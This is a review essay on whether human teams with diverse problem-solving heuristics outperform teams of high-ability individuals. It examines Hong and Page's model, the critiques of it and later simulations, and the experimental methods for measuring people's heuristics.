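# Do Human Teams with Diverse Heuristics Solve Problems Better? The Experimental Evidence

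## The question and the distinctions it needs

Heuristic diversity is how much a team's members differ in the rules they use to search for a solution. Economists and computer scientists have argued that it helps teams solve hard problems, because when one member can't find any more improvements, another who searches differently still can. The best-known formal model also predicts that a team of varied searchers can outperform a team of individually better searchers who resemble one another. Psychologists have compared mixed and uniform groups in the laboratory since the 1950s, but they mostly studied other kinds of difference, and only some of their work is relevant to this prediction.

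Suppose a print shop has three jobs for the day and one press, which starts at eight. A catalogue takes four hours and is due at one o'clock. The customer pays $50 if it is on time and nothing if it is late. A batch of menus and a batch of flyers take two hours each, are both due at noon, and bring in $30 each on the same terms. The jobs can run in six orders, but the shop's earnings depend only on when the catalogue runs. If it runs first, only the catalogue is on time, and the shop earns $50. If it runs second, only the job before it is on time, and the shop earns $30. If it runs last, the menus and flyers are both on time, and the shop earns $60.

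Three people each receive a schedule and try to improve it. Ines tries swapping neighbouring jobs and keeps the best result if it improves on her current schedule. Omar moves the last job to the front. Ruth swaps the first and last jobs. Each repeats their move until it stops helping. Do the three do better as a team because their methods differ, and does the answer depend on how they communicate?

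### Heuristics, landscapes and getting stuck

A heuristic is a rule that determines which alternatives a problem solver tries next, given the current solution. Someone scheduling three jobs doesn't need one, because they can list all six possible orders. But fifteen jobs can run in more than a trillion orders, so people need some rule for choosing which to try.

The landscape is the set of possible schedules, each with its takings. For someone who moves by swapping neighbouring jobs, it has two peaks, catalogue first and catalogue last, with a trough between them. A landscape with many separate peaks is called rugged. Given a schedule with the catalogue first, Ines can only move the catalogue into the middle or swap the two short jobs. Neither change earns more, so she stops at $50. That schedule is a local optimum for her because her heuristic cannot improve on it, even though a better schedule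 exists. It is not a local optimum for Ruth, who exchanges the first and last jobs and reaches $60 in one step.

Ability means how well a person does on the task alone. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, measure it as the average value of the points where a solver stops, with every starting point equally likely. The same measure works for the print shop.

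| Catalogue's place at the start | Takings at the start | Ines stops at | Omar stops at | Ruth stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 | $50 | $50 | $60 |
| Middle | $30 | $60 | $60 | $30 |
| Last | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Average | $47 | $57 | $57 | $50 |

Ines and Omar are the two strongest problem solvers, but teaming them up doesn't help. Although their rules differ, they get stuck on exactly the same schedules, so the team still averages $57. Ruth is the weakest of the three, yet when she works with either of the others, each starting from the best schedule the last one reached (relay search), the team earns $60 from every start. This is due to complementarity, meaning that her heuristic improves on solutions where the others get stuck, and theirs improve on solutions where she does. As Hong and Page point out, a group can get stuck only at a solution that is a local optimum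 for every member.

The numbers in this example are contrived. If the catalogue's fee were raised to $70, Omar would reach the best schedule from any start without help, and a more varied team would have nothing to add. The value of a given difference in heuristics depends on the problem. An experimenter who picks a task that one common method nearly always solves will find no benefit from diversity, however well the rest of the study is done.

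A perspective is the way a problem solver represents the problem and its possible solutions. Ines, Omar and Ruth all picture a row of three jobs. Someone else might ask which customers to satisfy and let the remaining work run late. She would compare the catalogue with the menus and flyers together, and that single comparison would give her the $60 answer without her having to pass through a worse solution first. People can differ in perspective, in heuristic or in both, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Hong and Page note that solvers with different perspectives and heuristics can act identically when one looks only at the solutions they move between.

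### Four kinds of diversity

Writers on teams use "diversity" to mean several things, which can be told apart in the print shop example. Heuristic diversity is difference in the rules people use to solve a problem, such as Ines's and Ruth's. Identity diversity is difference in characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or culture. Three people of different ages and nationalities may all use the same rule, such as swapping neighbouring jobs, while three sisters may use different rules.

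Diversity of information means that members know different things. Suppose Omar knows that the flyer customer will accept delivery at two. Running the catalogue first and the flyers second now earns $80, and nobody working from the old deadline could have discovered this, whatever their method of search. In his review *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, the psychologist Norman Maier (1967) listed a greater sum of knowledge and a greater number of approaches as two separate assets of groups. A machinist who fills a gap in an engineer's knowledge illustrates the first. For the second, he imagined researchers fighting a disease, one by making people immune to the germ, another by destroying its carrier, and a third by altering the environment in which it spreads. They could share every fact about the disease and still take different approaches.

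Skill diversity is the spread of individual ability within a team. It can exist without heuristic diversity, as when two people both swap neighbouring jobs but one keeps adding up the hours wrongly. Ines and Omar show the reverse, since they use different heuristics but are equally able.

Evidence about one of these kinds of diversity does not apply to another without a further premise. The usual argument for mixed teams is that people of different backgrounds approach problems differently, that teams with different approaches solve problems better, and that teams of mixed background therefore solve problems better. Hong and Page's model concerns only the second step. They describe the first, the link between identity and method, as a claim made by others that has "much to recommend it". They add that groups of mixed identity often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust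 among members. The argument therefore holds only if differences in identity match differences in method closely enough on the task in hand, and if the gain from varied methods exceeds any losses from mixing identities.

The same gap also blocks the reverse inference, though people notice this less. Bowers, Pharmer and Salas (2000), in *When member homogeneity is needed in work teams*, pooled 57 effect sizes from 13 studies, covering 567 teams and 2,258 people, to see whether teams do better when their members are alike in gender, ability and personality. Individual studies often found marked differences, but the combined results showed only a small advantage for mixed teams that was not statistically significant, and the result varied with the type and difficulty of the task. This is discouraging for anyone who expects mixing as such to help, but it is weak evidence against a benefit from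 heuristic diversity, because a person's heuristic may or may not be related to their gender, ability or personality.

The older literature uses many such substitutes. Seltzer and Kilmann (1977) mention experiments and field studies that composed or compared groups by dogmatism, dominance, acceptance of authority, academic preparation, age and sex. Their own model separates a group's composition with regard to people from its composition with regard to the task. Nearly forty years later, Mello and Rentsch (2015) complained in *Cognitive Diversity in Teams* that researchers define and measure cognitive diversity in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

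### What an experiment has to vary

An experiment that answers the question has to vary the team members' heuristics, ability and communication, or at least vary one and hold the other two constant.

To vary heuristics, experimenters must either find out which rule each person uses before the teams form or teach people a rule, and a personality questionnaire does neither.

Ability matters because a mixed team may win simply by having a more able member. Ines and Ruth together earn $60, while a team of two Ruths earns $50. But Ines alone would have earned $57, so most of the difference comes from her own ability. Only the members' solo scores can reveal this. Ability is hard to hold constant because, in the model, it depends on both the heuristic and the landscape, so an experimenter who changes people's heuristics will usually change how well they do alone. The solution is to find people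 who score about the same with different heuristics, and then check that they get stuck in different places. Ines and Omar would fail this check because they get stuck in the same places.

How team members communicate also matters. In relay search, a better schedule goes straight to the next person, who starts from it. People around a table also exchange opinions, doubts and enthusiasm, which can lead them to reject Ruth's better schedule. Maier reports a measure of this that he and his colleague L. Richard Hoffman devised for leaderless groups of three or four. For each proposed solution, they subtracted the number of unfavourable comments from the number of favourable ones. The first proposal to reach a balance of 15 became the group's choice about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its quality, and better proposals made afterwards got little real consideration. A vocal minority could bring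 a proposal to that threshold by itself. If a mixed team fails under such conditions, its methods may have been too alike, or someone may have found the right answer after the group had settled on another. An experiment with only one form of communication cannot separate these explanations.

Waugh's dissertation, *The Joint Effects of Group Composition and Instruction in Consensus-Seeking* (1996), came closer than most to the full design. Waugh sorted students by the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that classifies people partly by whether they prefer detailed facts or general patterns and whether they decide by logic or by personal values. Such preferences are cognitive styles, or stable leanings towards one way of processing information or approaching a task, and researchers often use them as a stand-in for heuristics. Waugh formed 38 groups, some alike in style and some mixed,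 and gave some groups of each kind instructions on how to reach a consensus. The task was "Lost on the Moon", in which people rank equipment by its usefulness to a stranded crew. Everyone ranked the items alone first, so that Waugh could compare each group with its average member and its best one.

The instructions improved performance on every measure. Composition had no detectable effect, and mixed groups gained no more from the instructions than uniform ones did. Earlier studies that Waugh reviews had found an advantage for mixed groups. In Kandell's 1992 study, mixed groups beat uniform groups on a complex decision, though only three of the thirteen mixed groups did better than their own best member. The evidence on style was therefore already divided, and Waugh's contribution to it is modest because the study had only 38 groups across four conditions. With fewer than ten groups per condition,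 it could miss a real effect of moderate size. The result for communication is more solid. Style does not identify a student's heuristic, because we cannot predict from a preference for facts over patterns which item the student would move up the list next.

Few studies vary heuristic diversity, ability and communication together, in large part because doing so takes so many people and so much testing. Two levels of each make eight conditions. Twenty teams of three in every condition require 480 people but yield only 160 team scores, and the experimenter has to test each person alone before the first team meets.

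### How the question arose

In 1959 Hoffman published an experiment on similarity of personality and group problem solving. He and Maier followed it in 1961 with a broader experiment on how mixing personalities affects both the quality of a group's solution and its members' acceptance of it. They used the Guilford-Zimmerman Temperament Survey, a questionnaire that scores traits such as sociability and restraint, to form some groups of people with similar profiles and others of people with dissimilar profiles, then compared the groups' solutions. Waugh counts both experiments among those that generally favoured the mixed groups. Maier later offered an explanation that resembles the formal models, but in words. He argued that individuals persist in one approach and get into ruts, and that members whose ruts differ can knock one another out of them. The experiments do not establish this explanation,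 because temperament affects how people argue and who dominates as well as how they search. For example, a group of four equally stubborn people might do badly for reasons unrelated to their heuristics.

The formal models began around 1990, when computer scientists, including Bernardo Huberman, studied how programs that search in different ways can solve problems jointly. In the early 2000s Lu Hong and Scott Page gave the idea a general mathematical form. In their 2004 paper, they compared diversity with ability directly and gave conditions under which a randomly chosen team outperforms a team of the best individual performers. The problem solvers in their model are computer agents that adopt any improvement another agent finds. Hong and Page acknowledge that the model ignores important features, including communication and learning.

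## The model behind the claim that diversity beats ability

### The simulation

Hong and Page support their claim with a computer simulation and a mathematical theorem. Critics have found different faults in each.

In the simulation, solvers search a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible solution with a random value between 0 and 100. The computer draws each value independently, which makes the landscape about as rugged as possible. An excellent solution can lie next to a terrible one, and knowing one point's value doesn't help a solver guess its neighbour's.

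All the solvers have the same perspective, meaning that they see the same ring in the same order. Only their heuristics differ. A heuristic is an ordered list of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one place clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. From its current position, it then checks four places ahead, then eleven, then one again, moving each time it finds a higher value. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Because the order of the steps matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

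Each solver first searches alone, and its score is its average result over all 2,000 starting points. Hong and Page then form two teams, one of the ten highest scorers and one of ten solvers picked at random. Both teams use relay search, with members taking turns until none can find an improvement. A team's score is also its average result over all starting points.

In one typical run, individual scores ranged from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 alone and scored 93.2 as a team. The ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 85.6 alone, but their team scored 94.7. The table gives averages over 50 runs, including runs with larger teams and longer steps.

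| Team size | Longest step | Best solvers: score | Random solvers: score | Best solvers: diversity | Random solvers: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing the lists of every pair of team members and taking the share of positions at which the step sizes differed. The best solvers were more alike than the random ones. When teams have twenty members, the team of the best includes lower-ranked solvers, so it becomes more varied and the random team's lead shrinks from about two points to one. When steps can be as long as 20, there are 6,840 possible solvers, the random team becomes even more varied, and its lead grows to more than two and a half points.

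These leads are small but consistent. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 landscapes. The random team averaged 94.82 and the best team 92.53, and the random team scored higher on 97.6 per cent of the landscapes.

The random team is also only slightly less able than the top team. In the run described above, only three points separated the best of the 1,320 solvers from the worst, and the random ten were on average a point and a half weaker than the top ten. Hong and Page introduce their question with a firm whose job applicants score between 60 and 90 per cent on a test, a spread ten times as wide. The simulation does not test whether diversity could make up for an ability gap that large.

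### A ring of six points

A much smaller ring shows how a weaker team can win. Its six points, numbered 0 to 5, have the values 100, 20, 40, 80, 30 and 50. Solver A checks steps of 1 and then 2, Solver B checks steps of 2 and then 1, and Solver C checks only a step of 3.

Suppose A starts at point 1, which is worth 20. It checks one step ahead and moves to point 2, worth 40. It then checks two steps ahead, but point 4 is worth only 30, so it stays at point 2. It checks one step ahead again and moves to point 3, worth 80. Points 4 and 5 are both worth less, so A stops. A searches the same way from the other starting points.

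| Starting point | Value there | A stops at | B stops at | C stops at | A with C stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Average | 53 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 100 |

A and B are the best solvers, scoring 90 each, while C scores 60. If we pick a team of two by ability, we get A and B, who still score 90 together because both get stuck at point 3. A and C together always reach 100, because point 0 is the only local optimum they share. When A gets stuck at point 3, C jumps three places to point 0, and when C gets stuck at point 4 or 5, A can move on. B and C also score 100 together, so two different solvers picked at random from the three would average about 97, against 90 for the top two.

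The example also shows a weakness in the diversity percentages. By Hong and Page's measure, A and B are completely different because their lists, (1, 2) and (2, 1), disagree in both positions, yet they finish at the same point from every start. The same problem arises with lists of three. The lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) also count as completely different, although both solvers have the same three steps and therefore get stuck at the same points. A team benefits when its members' steps complement each other, and position-by-position disagreement is only a rough guide to whether they do.

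### The theorem

The theorem leaves out step sizes altogether. Hong and Page describe a solver only by where it ends up from each starting point. On that description A and B are one and the same solver. No solver ever ends lower than it began, and a solver that searches again from its own stopping point stays there. Three further assumptions concern the set of available solvers:

- Difficulty: no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
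- Diversity: at every solution except the best one, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- Unique best solver: exactly one kind of solver has the highest average score.

The theorem compares two teams of the same size. One consists of the best performers in a large pool of solvers drawn at random, with every kind of solver having some chance of selection. The other is drawn separately at random. Hong and Page proved that, with probability one, there are a pool size and a team size for which the random team outperforms the team of best performers.

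The six-point ring meets all these conditions. It has two kinds of solver, A (which now includes B) and C. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, the pool holds 100 solvers and each team has ten members. The pool will almost certainly contain more than ten A solvers, so the team of the ten best will be all A and score 90. A random team will score 100 unless all ten members are the same kind, which has a 1 in 512 chance.

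The general proof follows the same two steps. Let M be the number of possible solutions, m the chance that a single draw yields the rarest kind of solver, and n the size of the random team. The chance that all n members share a local optimum other than the best solution is at most (M − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so a large enough random team almost always finds the best solution. The second step concerns the team of top individual performers. A finite set of solutions allows only finitely many kinds of solver, and one kind is the best. A large enough pool contains more solvers of that kind than the team has places. The "best" team then consists of identical solvers, who all get stuck at the same solutions and do no better than one of them alone.

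Hong and Page call this sameness "an artifact of the finite version" of their theorem and report that in a more general version the top solvers are similar but need not be identical. The result also depends on the size of the team and the size of the pool. A small random team may lack a heuristic it needs, while a best team that is large relative to the pool has to include different kinds of solver, which makes it diverse too.

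### Objections to the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, found that the theorem was false as originally stated. Her counterexample has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver goes straight from the worst solution to the best but stays at either of the middle ones. A second solver always moves from one middle solution to the other, and a third always moves back. At every solution except the best, then, at least one solver can move, which is all that the formal version of the diversity assumption required. But a team that starts at a middle solution only moves back and forth between the two, which are equally good, and never reaches the best. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the theorem. Grim and colleagues note that Page had already added a sufficient condition in his 2007 book.

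Thompson's more serious complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. It assumes that any one solver will sometimes fail and that all the solvers together will always succeed, so it is unsurprising that a team with at least one solver of every kind beats a team of copies of the best one. She adds that people aren't copies. Ten copies of one algorithm for painting a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would probably divide the work. The theorem would apply to hiring only if an employer could hire unlimited copies of every applicant.

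Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that once the random team is large enough for the proof to work, it always includes the best solver. The theorem therefore never compares the best solver with a team of weaker ones. In the six-point ring, for example, no team reaches 100 without A or B.

The assumption that there is a unique best solver can also fail. Hong and Page wrote that it holds whenever all starting points are equally likely and no two solutions have the same value, but Romaniega shows that this is wrong. For example, in a problem with four solutions worth 10, 40, 50 and 100, one solver might get from 50 to 100 but get stuck at 10 and at 40, while another gets from 10 or 40 to 50 but gets stuck there. Both average 62.5, and together they always reach 100, so here no team can beat the two best solvers. Exact ties like this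 are rare, but measurements of human ability contain error, so several people with quite different methods may be impossible to rank.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, has used the theorem to defend democratic decision-making. In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, she and Sakai (2024) answer the charge that the theorem is trivial. They point out that the conclusion of every theorem is contained in its premises, and they think this one is still worth having because most people expect a group of the best individuals to be the best group. That is a reasonable defence of the theorem as a corrective to intuition, but it doesn't help anyone predict how ten particular people will do on a particular problem.

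The theorem also cannot explain the simulation, although Hong and Page offer it for that purpose. Thompson considers the second-highest point on the ring of 2,000. With steps of up to 20, a solver there can improve only if the highest point is within the next 20 places, which has about a one in a hundred chance. Otherwise every solver gets stuck there, and the diversity assumption fails.

Romaniega's objection to the theorem, that the random team always contains the best solver, doesn't apply to the simulation. Ten solvers drawn at random from 1,320 include any of the top ten only about 7 per cent of the time, yet the random team nearly always wins. The simulation therefore gives better evidence than the theorem does that a team of weaker solvers can beat a team of stronger ones. Grim and colleagues also regard the simulation as the main support for the claim that diversity beats ability.

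### Randomness or diversity

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but explained it differently. She argued that the random team benefited from randomness, not diversity. Computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. If diversity were the cause, she reasoned, the most diverse teams should do even better. To test this, she built several teams of ten with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure. Each did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

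The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). According to Grim and colleagues, including Singer, he showed that diverse teams clearly outperform random ones when diversity is measured in some other ways. The measure matters because a team can get the maximum score on the original one while using few step sizes. For example, if ten solvers have the lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on round to (10, 1, 2), their lists differ in every position, but none of them tries a step longer than 10.

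Coverage, the number of different step sizes among a team's members, is a better measure. When Grim and colleagues built teams to have the greatest possible coverage, with no random selection, those teams significantly outperformed the random ones. This is hard to explain if randomness made the random teams good.

Thompson's own data also support this. She lists the ten best solvers from one run, with steps of up to 20, alongside a random team of ten. The two teams score fairly similarly on the original measure, with totals of 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. But the best ten use only ten of the twenty step sizes, while the random ten use nineteen. Three of the best solvers have the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders.

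Singer's reply therefore seems right about what happens inside the simulation, but it doesn't answer another of Thompson's objections. The original measure counts disagreements between lists of numbers, and she observes that we could just as well call the result "hostility" and conclude that hostile teams beat able ones. Grim and colleagues respond that a complaint about artificiality would apply to almost any computer model in the social sciences. That is true, but it doesn't show whether people's methods differ in the way the solvers' lists do, and neither would more simulations.

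The random team may also do better simply because it can try every step size. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, calculated that with ten solvers and twelve step sizes, the random team has all twelve in nearly half of cases. Complete coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the random team's lead was larger with twenty step sizes, where ten random solvers have about sixteen of them on average. But three or four people working on a real problem will have only a small fraction of the possible approaches between them, so the simulation is a poor guide to how they will do.

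### When ability carries over to new problems

The solvers in the original simulation aren't able in the ordinary sense of being likely to do well on the next problem too. Grim and colleagues listed the nine best heuristics on each of ten random landscapes. All nine contained the steps 4 and 12 on the first landscape, but none contained either step on the second or third. Since the values are random, a heuristic that suits one landscape has no advantage on another, and Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" solvers might be better described as the luckiest.

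They therefore made the landscapes smoother by giving random values only to points some distance apart and drawing straight lines between them. The smoothing factor is the average distance between those points. At a factor of 5, for example, the ring has slopes that a solver can climb one step at a time.

On smoothed landscapes, a solver that did well on one ring tended to do well on others of the same kind, and certain steps were repeatedly useful. At a smoothing factor of 5, steps of 1 and 12 each appeared in more than 99 per cent of the top heuristics. A step of 1 climbs a slope to its top, and a step of 12, the longest available, has the best chance of crossing a valley to the next slope.

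The random team kept its lead up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Beyond that, the team of the best solvers won by a small but consistent margin. At a factor of 6, the best team scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. The top solvers were still very similar, but here the steps they shared were the ones that worked. So finding that the ablest people on a task use similar methods isn't enough to show that a more diverse team would do better. Their similarity must also make them miss better solutions that another team could find.

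Other changes restored diversity's advantage. At a smoothing factor of 8, random teams overtook teams of the best solvers once the longest available step was raised to 24. As a rough rule, Grim and colleagues found that random teams win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. Random selection also did better as teams grew. The best solvers did better in small teams, so experiments with teams of three test the idea under conditions where the simulations support it least. In many settings, a mixture of top and random solvers did better than either alone.

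Across the wider range of landscapes, the results also depended on whether solvers worked in turn or simultaneously, although Hong and Page had reported that this did not seem to matter. In a "tournament", all members search from the same point at once, the team adopts the best result, and everyone starts again from there. Random teams using this method won in many of the cases where the best solvers had won under relay search.

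In an earlier paper, *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021), Reijula and Kuorikoski took another approach to the weakness in the notion of ability. They criticised the original model for its "impoverished implementation of the problem-solving task" and added a staircase to the random ring, a series of points of increasing value that a solver can climb only with a particular combination of steps, such as 5 and 12. A solver with the right combination can go a long way, so ability in this model can mean having that combination.

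When climbing the staircase required three different steps, teams of the most able solvers generally won, but their lead shrank as teams grew and disappeared above ten members. When the staircase required more steps and the teams were large, random teams had a slight advantage. This looks more like a real trade-off than the original simulation does, because a small team on a fairly simple problem needs people who know what to do, while a large team on a complicated one has more use for members who bring a missing step.

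Reijula and Kuorikoski also tried a different representation of problem solving, which Hong and Page had introduced in 2001. A solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and each heuristic reverses some of them. This is closer to how we think of real decisions, but random and high-ability teams did about equally well once the starting points and the order of the heuristics were varied. Reijula and Kuorikoski attribute this partly to the representation itself. Reversing the same decisions twice undoes the change, so a solver with four heuristics can reach at most 2⁴ = 16 strings, however many are possible. They conclude that diversity may well beat ability in many contexts, but that establishing this requires better models and preferably experiments.

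Landemore and Sakai draw a more favourable conclusion from the same body of work. They searched 2,662 publications that cite the original paper or Page's book for studies that repeated or modified the model. In their reading, the results generally support including a wide range of people when a problem is unpredictable, and giving experts a larger role as it becomes more predictable. This fits the results on smoothed landscapes. But variants of one model tend to share its assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf similarly complains that researchers have rarely studied the trade-off in radically different frameworks, and sets up a new one in which small groups discuss a question and choose between two answers.

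Hong and Page's simulation and its variants assume that every solver recognises a better solution on seeing it, even though solvers differ in how well they search. This assumption is especially doubtful for people, since judging solutions is a separate skill from finding them. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) draws a corresponding distinction in discussing how firms learn from one another. Variety among searchers can stand in for individual ability because the group tries more moves, but variety among the options makes the ability to evaluate them more valuable because there is more to gain from choosing well. A human team that produces five different proposals and can't tell which is best may need an able member more than a team with only one proposal does.

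### Five claims that experiments can test

The model and its critics leave five claims that experimenters can put to people.

1. At equal ability, more heuristic diversity helps a team. Hong and Page treated this as already well accepted and built on it. A test needs people who are equally able but get stuck in different places, which rules out pairs like solvers A and B.

2. A less able but diverse team can beat a team of the ablest individuals. Since the claim is only that this can happen, one sound demonstration would support it, and a failure on one task would not refute it. It would be more useful to know how large a gap in ability diversity can overcome, given that the gap in the simulation was so small. Experimenters should also report whether the diverse team included one of the top performers, since a team that has one is a weaker test of the claim.

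3. Top performers use similar heuristics. Without this, choosing people by ability would not reduce diversity, and there would be no need to choose between the two. Hong and Page agree that the ideal team is both able and diverse, and argue that the very best solvers in a large pool can't be. This claim needs no teams at all. It is enough to rank people by how well they do alone and compare the methods of those at the top with the methods of everyone else.

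4. The way members exchange solutions matters little. More exactly, it should not change which of the two teams wins. Hong and Page accept that it can change how well a team does, and the tournament results already cast doubt on the stronger claim. Later models have also begun to allow for miscommunication. A test has to put both diverse and high-ability teams through at least two forms of exchange.

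5. The benefit needs a hard problem. In the theorem, a problem is hard if no single solver always finds the best solution. Reijula (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, reached a similar result with a different model of a scientific community, in which diversity paid off only when the problems were difficult enough. The prediction for people is that a diverse team's advantage will appear on a hard version of a task and disappear on an easy one. Making the landscape smoother is not a reliable way to make the task easier. In Grim and colleagues' simulations, both kinds of team scored lower on smoothed landscapes than on random ones, because the valleys were wider and the solvers' steps were often too short to cross them.

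## How researchers measure the heuristics people use

The programmer of a simulation writes each solver's heuristic, but an experimenter working with people has to infer the heuristic or teach it. Researchers have asked people how they approached a task, given them questionnaires about their general style of thinking, worked out rules from their recorded moves, and trained them in particular methods.

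People's heuristics are harder to measure than those of simulated solvers, partly because people switch heuristics during a task. Ines might swap neighbouring jobs for ten minutes, see no further improvement and start moving jobs to the front. People also adapt to their teammates, so Omar might copy Ruth's exchange of the first and last jobs once he has seen it work. As Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, the solvers in Hong and Page's model have fixed heuristics that take no account of what other members do. People's heuristics can change, so a measurement taken before the team forms may be out of date soon after the team starts work.

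### Asking people how they worked

In *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) asked participants how they approached the task, which was to assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student was worth a certain number of points in each room, and some students could not share a room or live next door to each other. Participants answered the question after working alone on five of these problems. "Optimizers" preferred to put every student in their highest-scoring room and then fix the conflicts. "Resolvers" preferred to place the students with conflicts first and then look for better rooms.

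The researchers wanted a measure that stays consistent for each person across tasks, divides the sample fairly evenly, and has little to do with skill. Participants' descriptions of their own methods had a test-retest reliability of 0.74, within the usually recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9 (1 would be perfect consistency). The descriptions also correlated strongly with what participants had done during the task, so they seem to have been fairly accurate.

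That reliability is respectable for individuals but less so for teams. If the two styles are equally common, a reliability of 0.74 means that about 13 per cent of people would give a different answer on a second occasion. A team of three who all gave the same answer the first time would have a one in three chance of counting as mixed the second time. The reliability of the label "mixed" or "uniform" for such teams is 0.74 squared, or about 0.55.

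The two categories are also broad. Two resolvers might both start with the conflicts, but one might then swap pairs of students while the other moves one student at a time, and they could get stuck in different places. Optimizers, by definition, also switch from chasing points to removing conflicts. The survey question records the order of those stages but not the moves within them. Answers about solo work also don't establish what people do in a team. A resolver who sees two teammates already dealing with the conflicts may reasonably look for better rooms instead.

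### Questionnaires about general style

A general questionnaire has the advantage of working with any task. Almaatouq and colleagues cite Blazhenkova and Kozhevnikov's 2009 model of object, spatial and verbal styles as an example. People who favour object imagery picture things in colour and detail, while those who favour spatial imagery picture layout and how parts fit together. Researchers also distinguish adaptors, who like to improve things within the existing rules, from innovators, who would rather change the rules. In *Building effective student project teams*, Alegbeleye and Friedel (2024) examined whether a team's mix of these problem-solving styles was related to its teamwork and effectiveness.

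Reliability means that people answer consistently, but consistent answers here don't identify the heuristic a person uses, just as the Myers-Briggs types didn't in Waugh's study.

*Cognitive Diversity in Teams* sorts the field's many concepts by how stable they are. Cognitive style is stable by definition, which makes it convenient to measure. But researchers can't use it to detect the changes that matter, because a person's style score stays the same when they switch to a new heuristic or copy a teammate's heuristic.

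### Inferring the rule from recorded moves

Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2019), in *Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic*, studied people's behaviour rather than their self-reports. Fifty people searched for valuable squares on a 63-by-63 grid. They could see the values of their own square and its eight neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, they could move one square or stay put. The landscape of values was either rich, with many peaks, or poor, with few.

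In poor landscapes people tended to move diagonally, so that their combined paths formed an X. This makes sense because a diagonal step reveals up to five new squares, while a step up, down or sideways reveals three at most. In rich landscapes the X disappeared. Yahosseini and Moussaïd reproduced both patterns with a single heuristic. Their simulated searcher gives priority to squares it has not visited, then to the highest value among those, and breaks ties by choosing the square that will reveal the most new ones. In a poor landscape most of the visible squares are worthless, so values often tie and the searcher chooses by how many new squares each move will reveal. Some of what looks like switching between heuristics may therefore be one rule applied in different landscapes.

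The three preferences accounted for 68.8 per cent of people's decisions. Simple hill climbing, in which the searcher always moves to the best neighbouring square, predicted people's earnings nearly as well as the full rule. Its error was 5.1, compared with 2.8 for the full rule and 82 for random search. But hill climbing didn't produce the X. People with different heuristics can earn much the same, so an experimenter needs their paths as well as their scores to tell the heuristics apart.

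For research on diversity, the main drawback is that Yahosseini and Moussaïd fitted one rule to everyone. They also gave every simulated searcher the same 17 per cent chance of choosing at random in each round. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it treats as noise the differences between people that a study of diverse teams has to measure. Fitting a separate rule to each person would require recording many more moves per person.

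The researchers did measure one difference between individuals. In two further phases, people earned the value of the square where they finished, so anyone who explored beyond a good square had to leave time to get back. With 12 rounds left, a person can go six squares out and return, and someone who turns back after three has a "safety level" of 0.5. In the fitted model, the average level was 0.81 when people searched along a line and 0.39 when they searched a grid. Individuals' levels in the two phases correlated at 0.42, which means that a person's level in one phase accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Measurement error may partly explain why the correlation wasn't higher, but the lower average on the grid shows that people searched differently when the problem changed. A heuristic inferred from a practice task may therefore not be the one people use on the team's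 task, even when they work on it alone.

Everyone in this experiment searched alone. Software can log a team's moves just as easily, but those moves are harder to analyze. If Omar tries Ruth's exchange just after she used it, researchers can't tell from the log alone whether he would have tried it anyway.

### Training people to use a method

Researchers who assign methods at random don't have to find out who uses which, and they can separate the effects of method from those of personality and experience. In *When Diversity in Training Improves Dyadic Problem Solving*, Canham, Wiley and Mayer (2011) taught students to solve binomial probability problems, such as finding the chance of three heads in five coin tosses. Some students had a lesson on the procedure, and others had a lesson on the concepts behind it. The students then worked in pairs by computer chat. Pairs with the same lesson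 were more accurate on standard problems, while pairs with different lessons were more accurate on problems that required applying what they had learned in a new way.

The lessons affected more than how students searched. Pairs with the same lesson felt they had more in common, but they spent a larger share of their time on details such as checking messages, and less of it developing solutions, than pairs with different lessons. Better discussion could explain the mixed pairs' success on the new problems even if neither partner's method worked where the other's failed. Lessons also convey information. In *Can Group Knowledge Diversity be Created On-the-Fly?*, Hibbard and Corter trained the two members of a pair on different parts of a transport-network design problem and described the result as diversity of knowledge.

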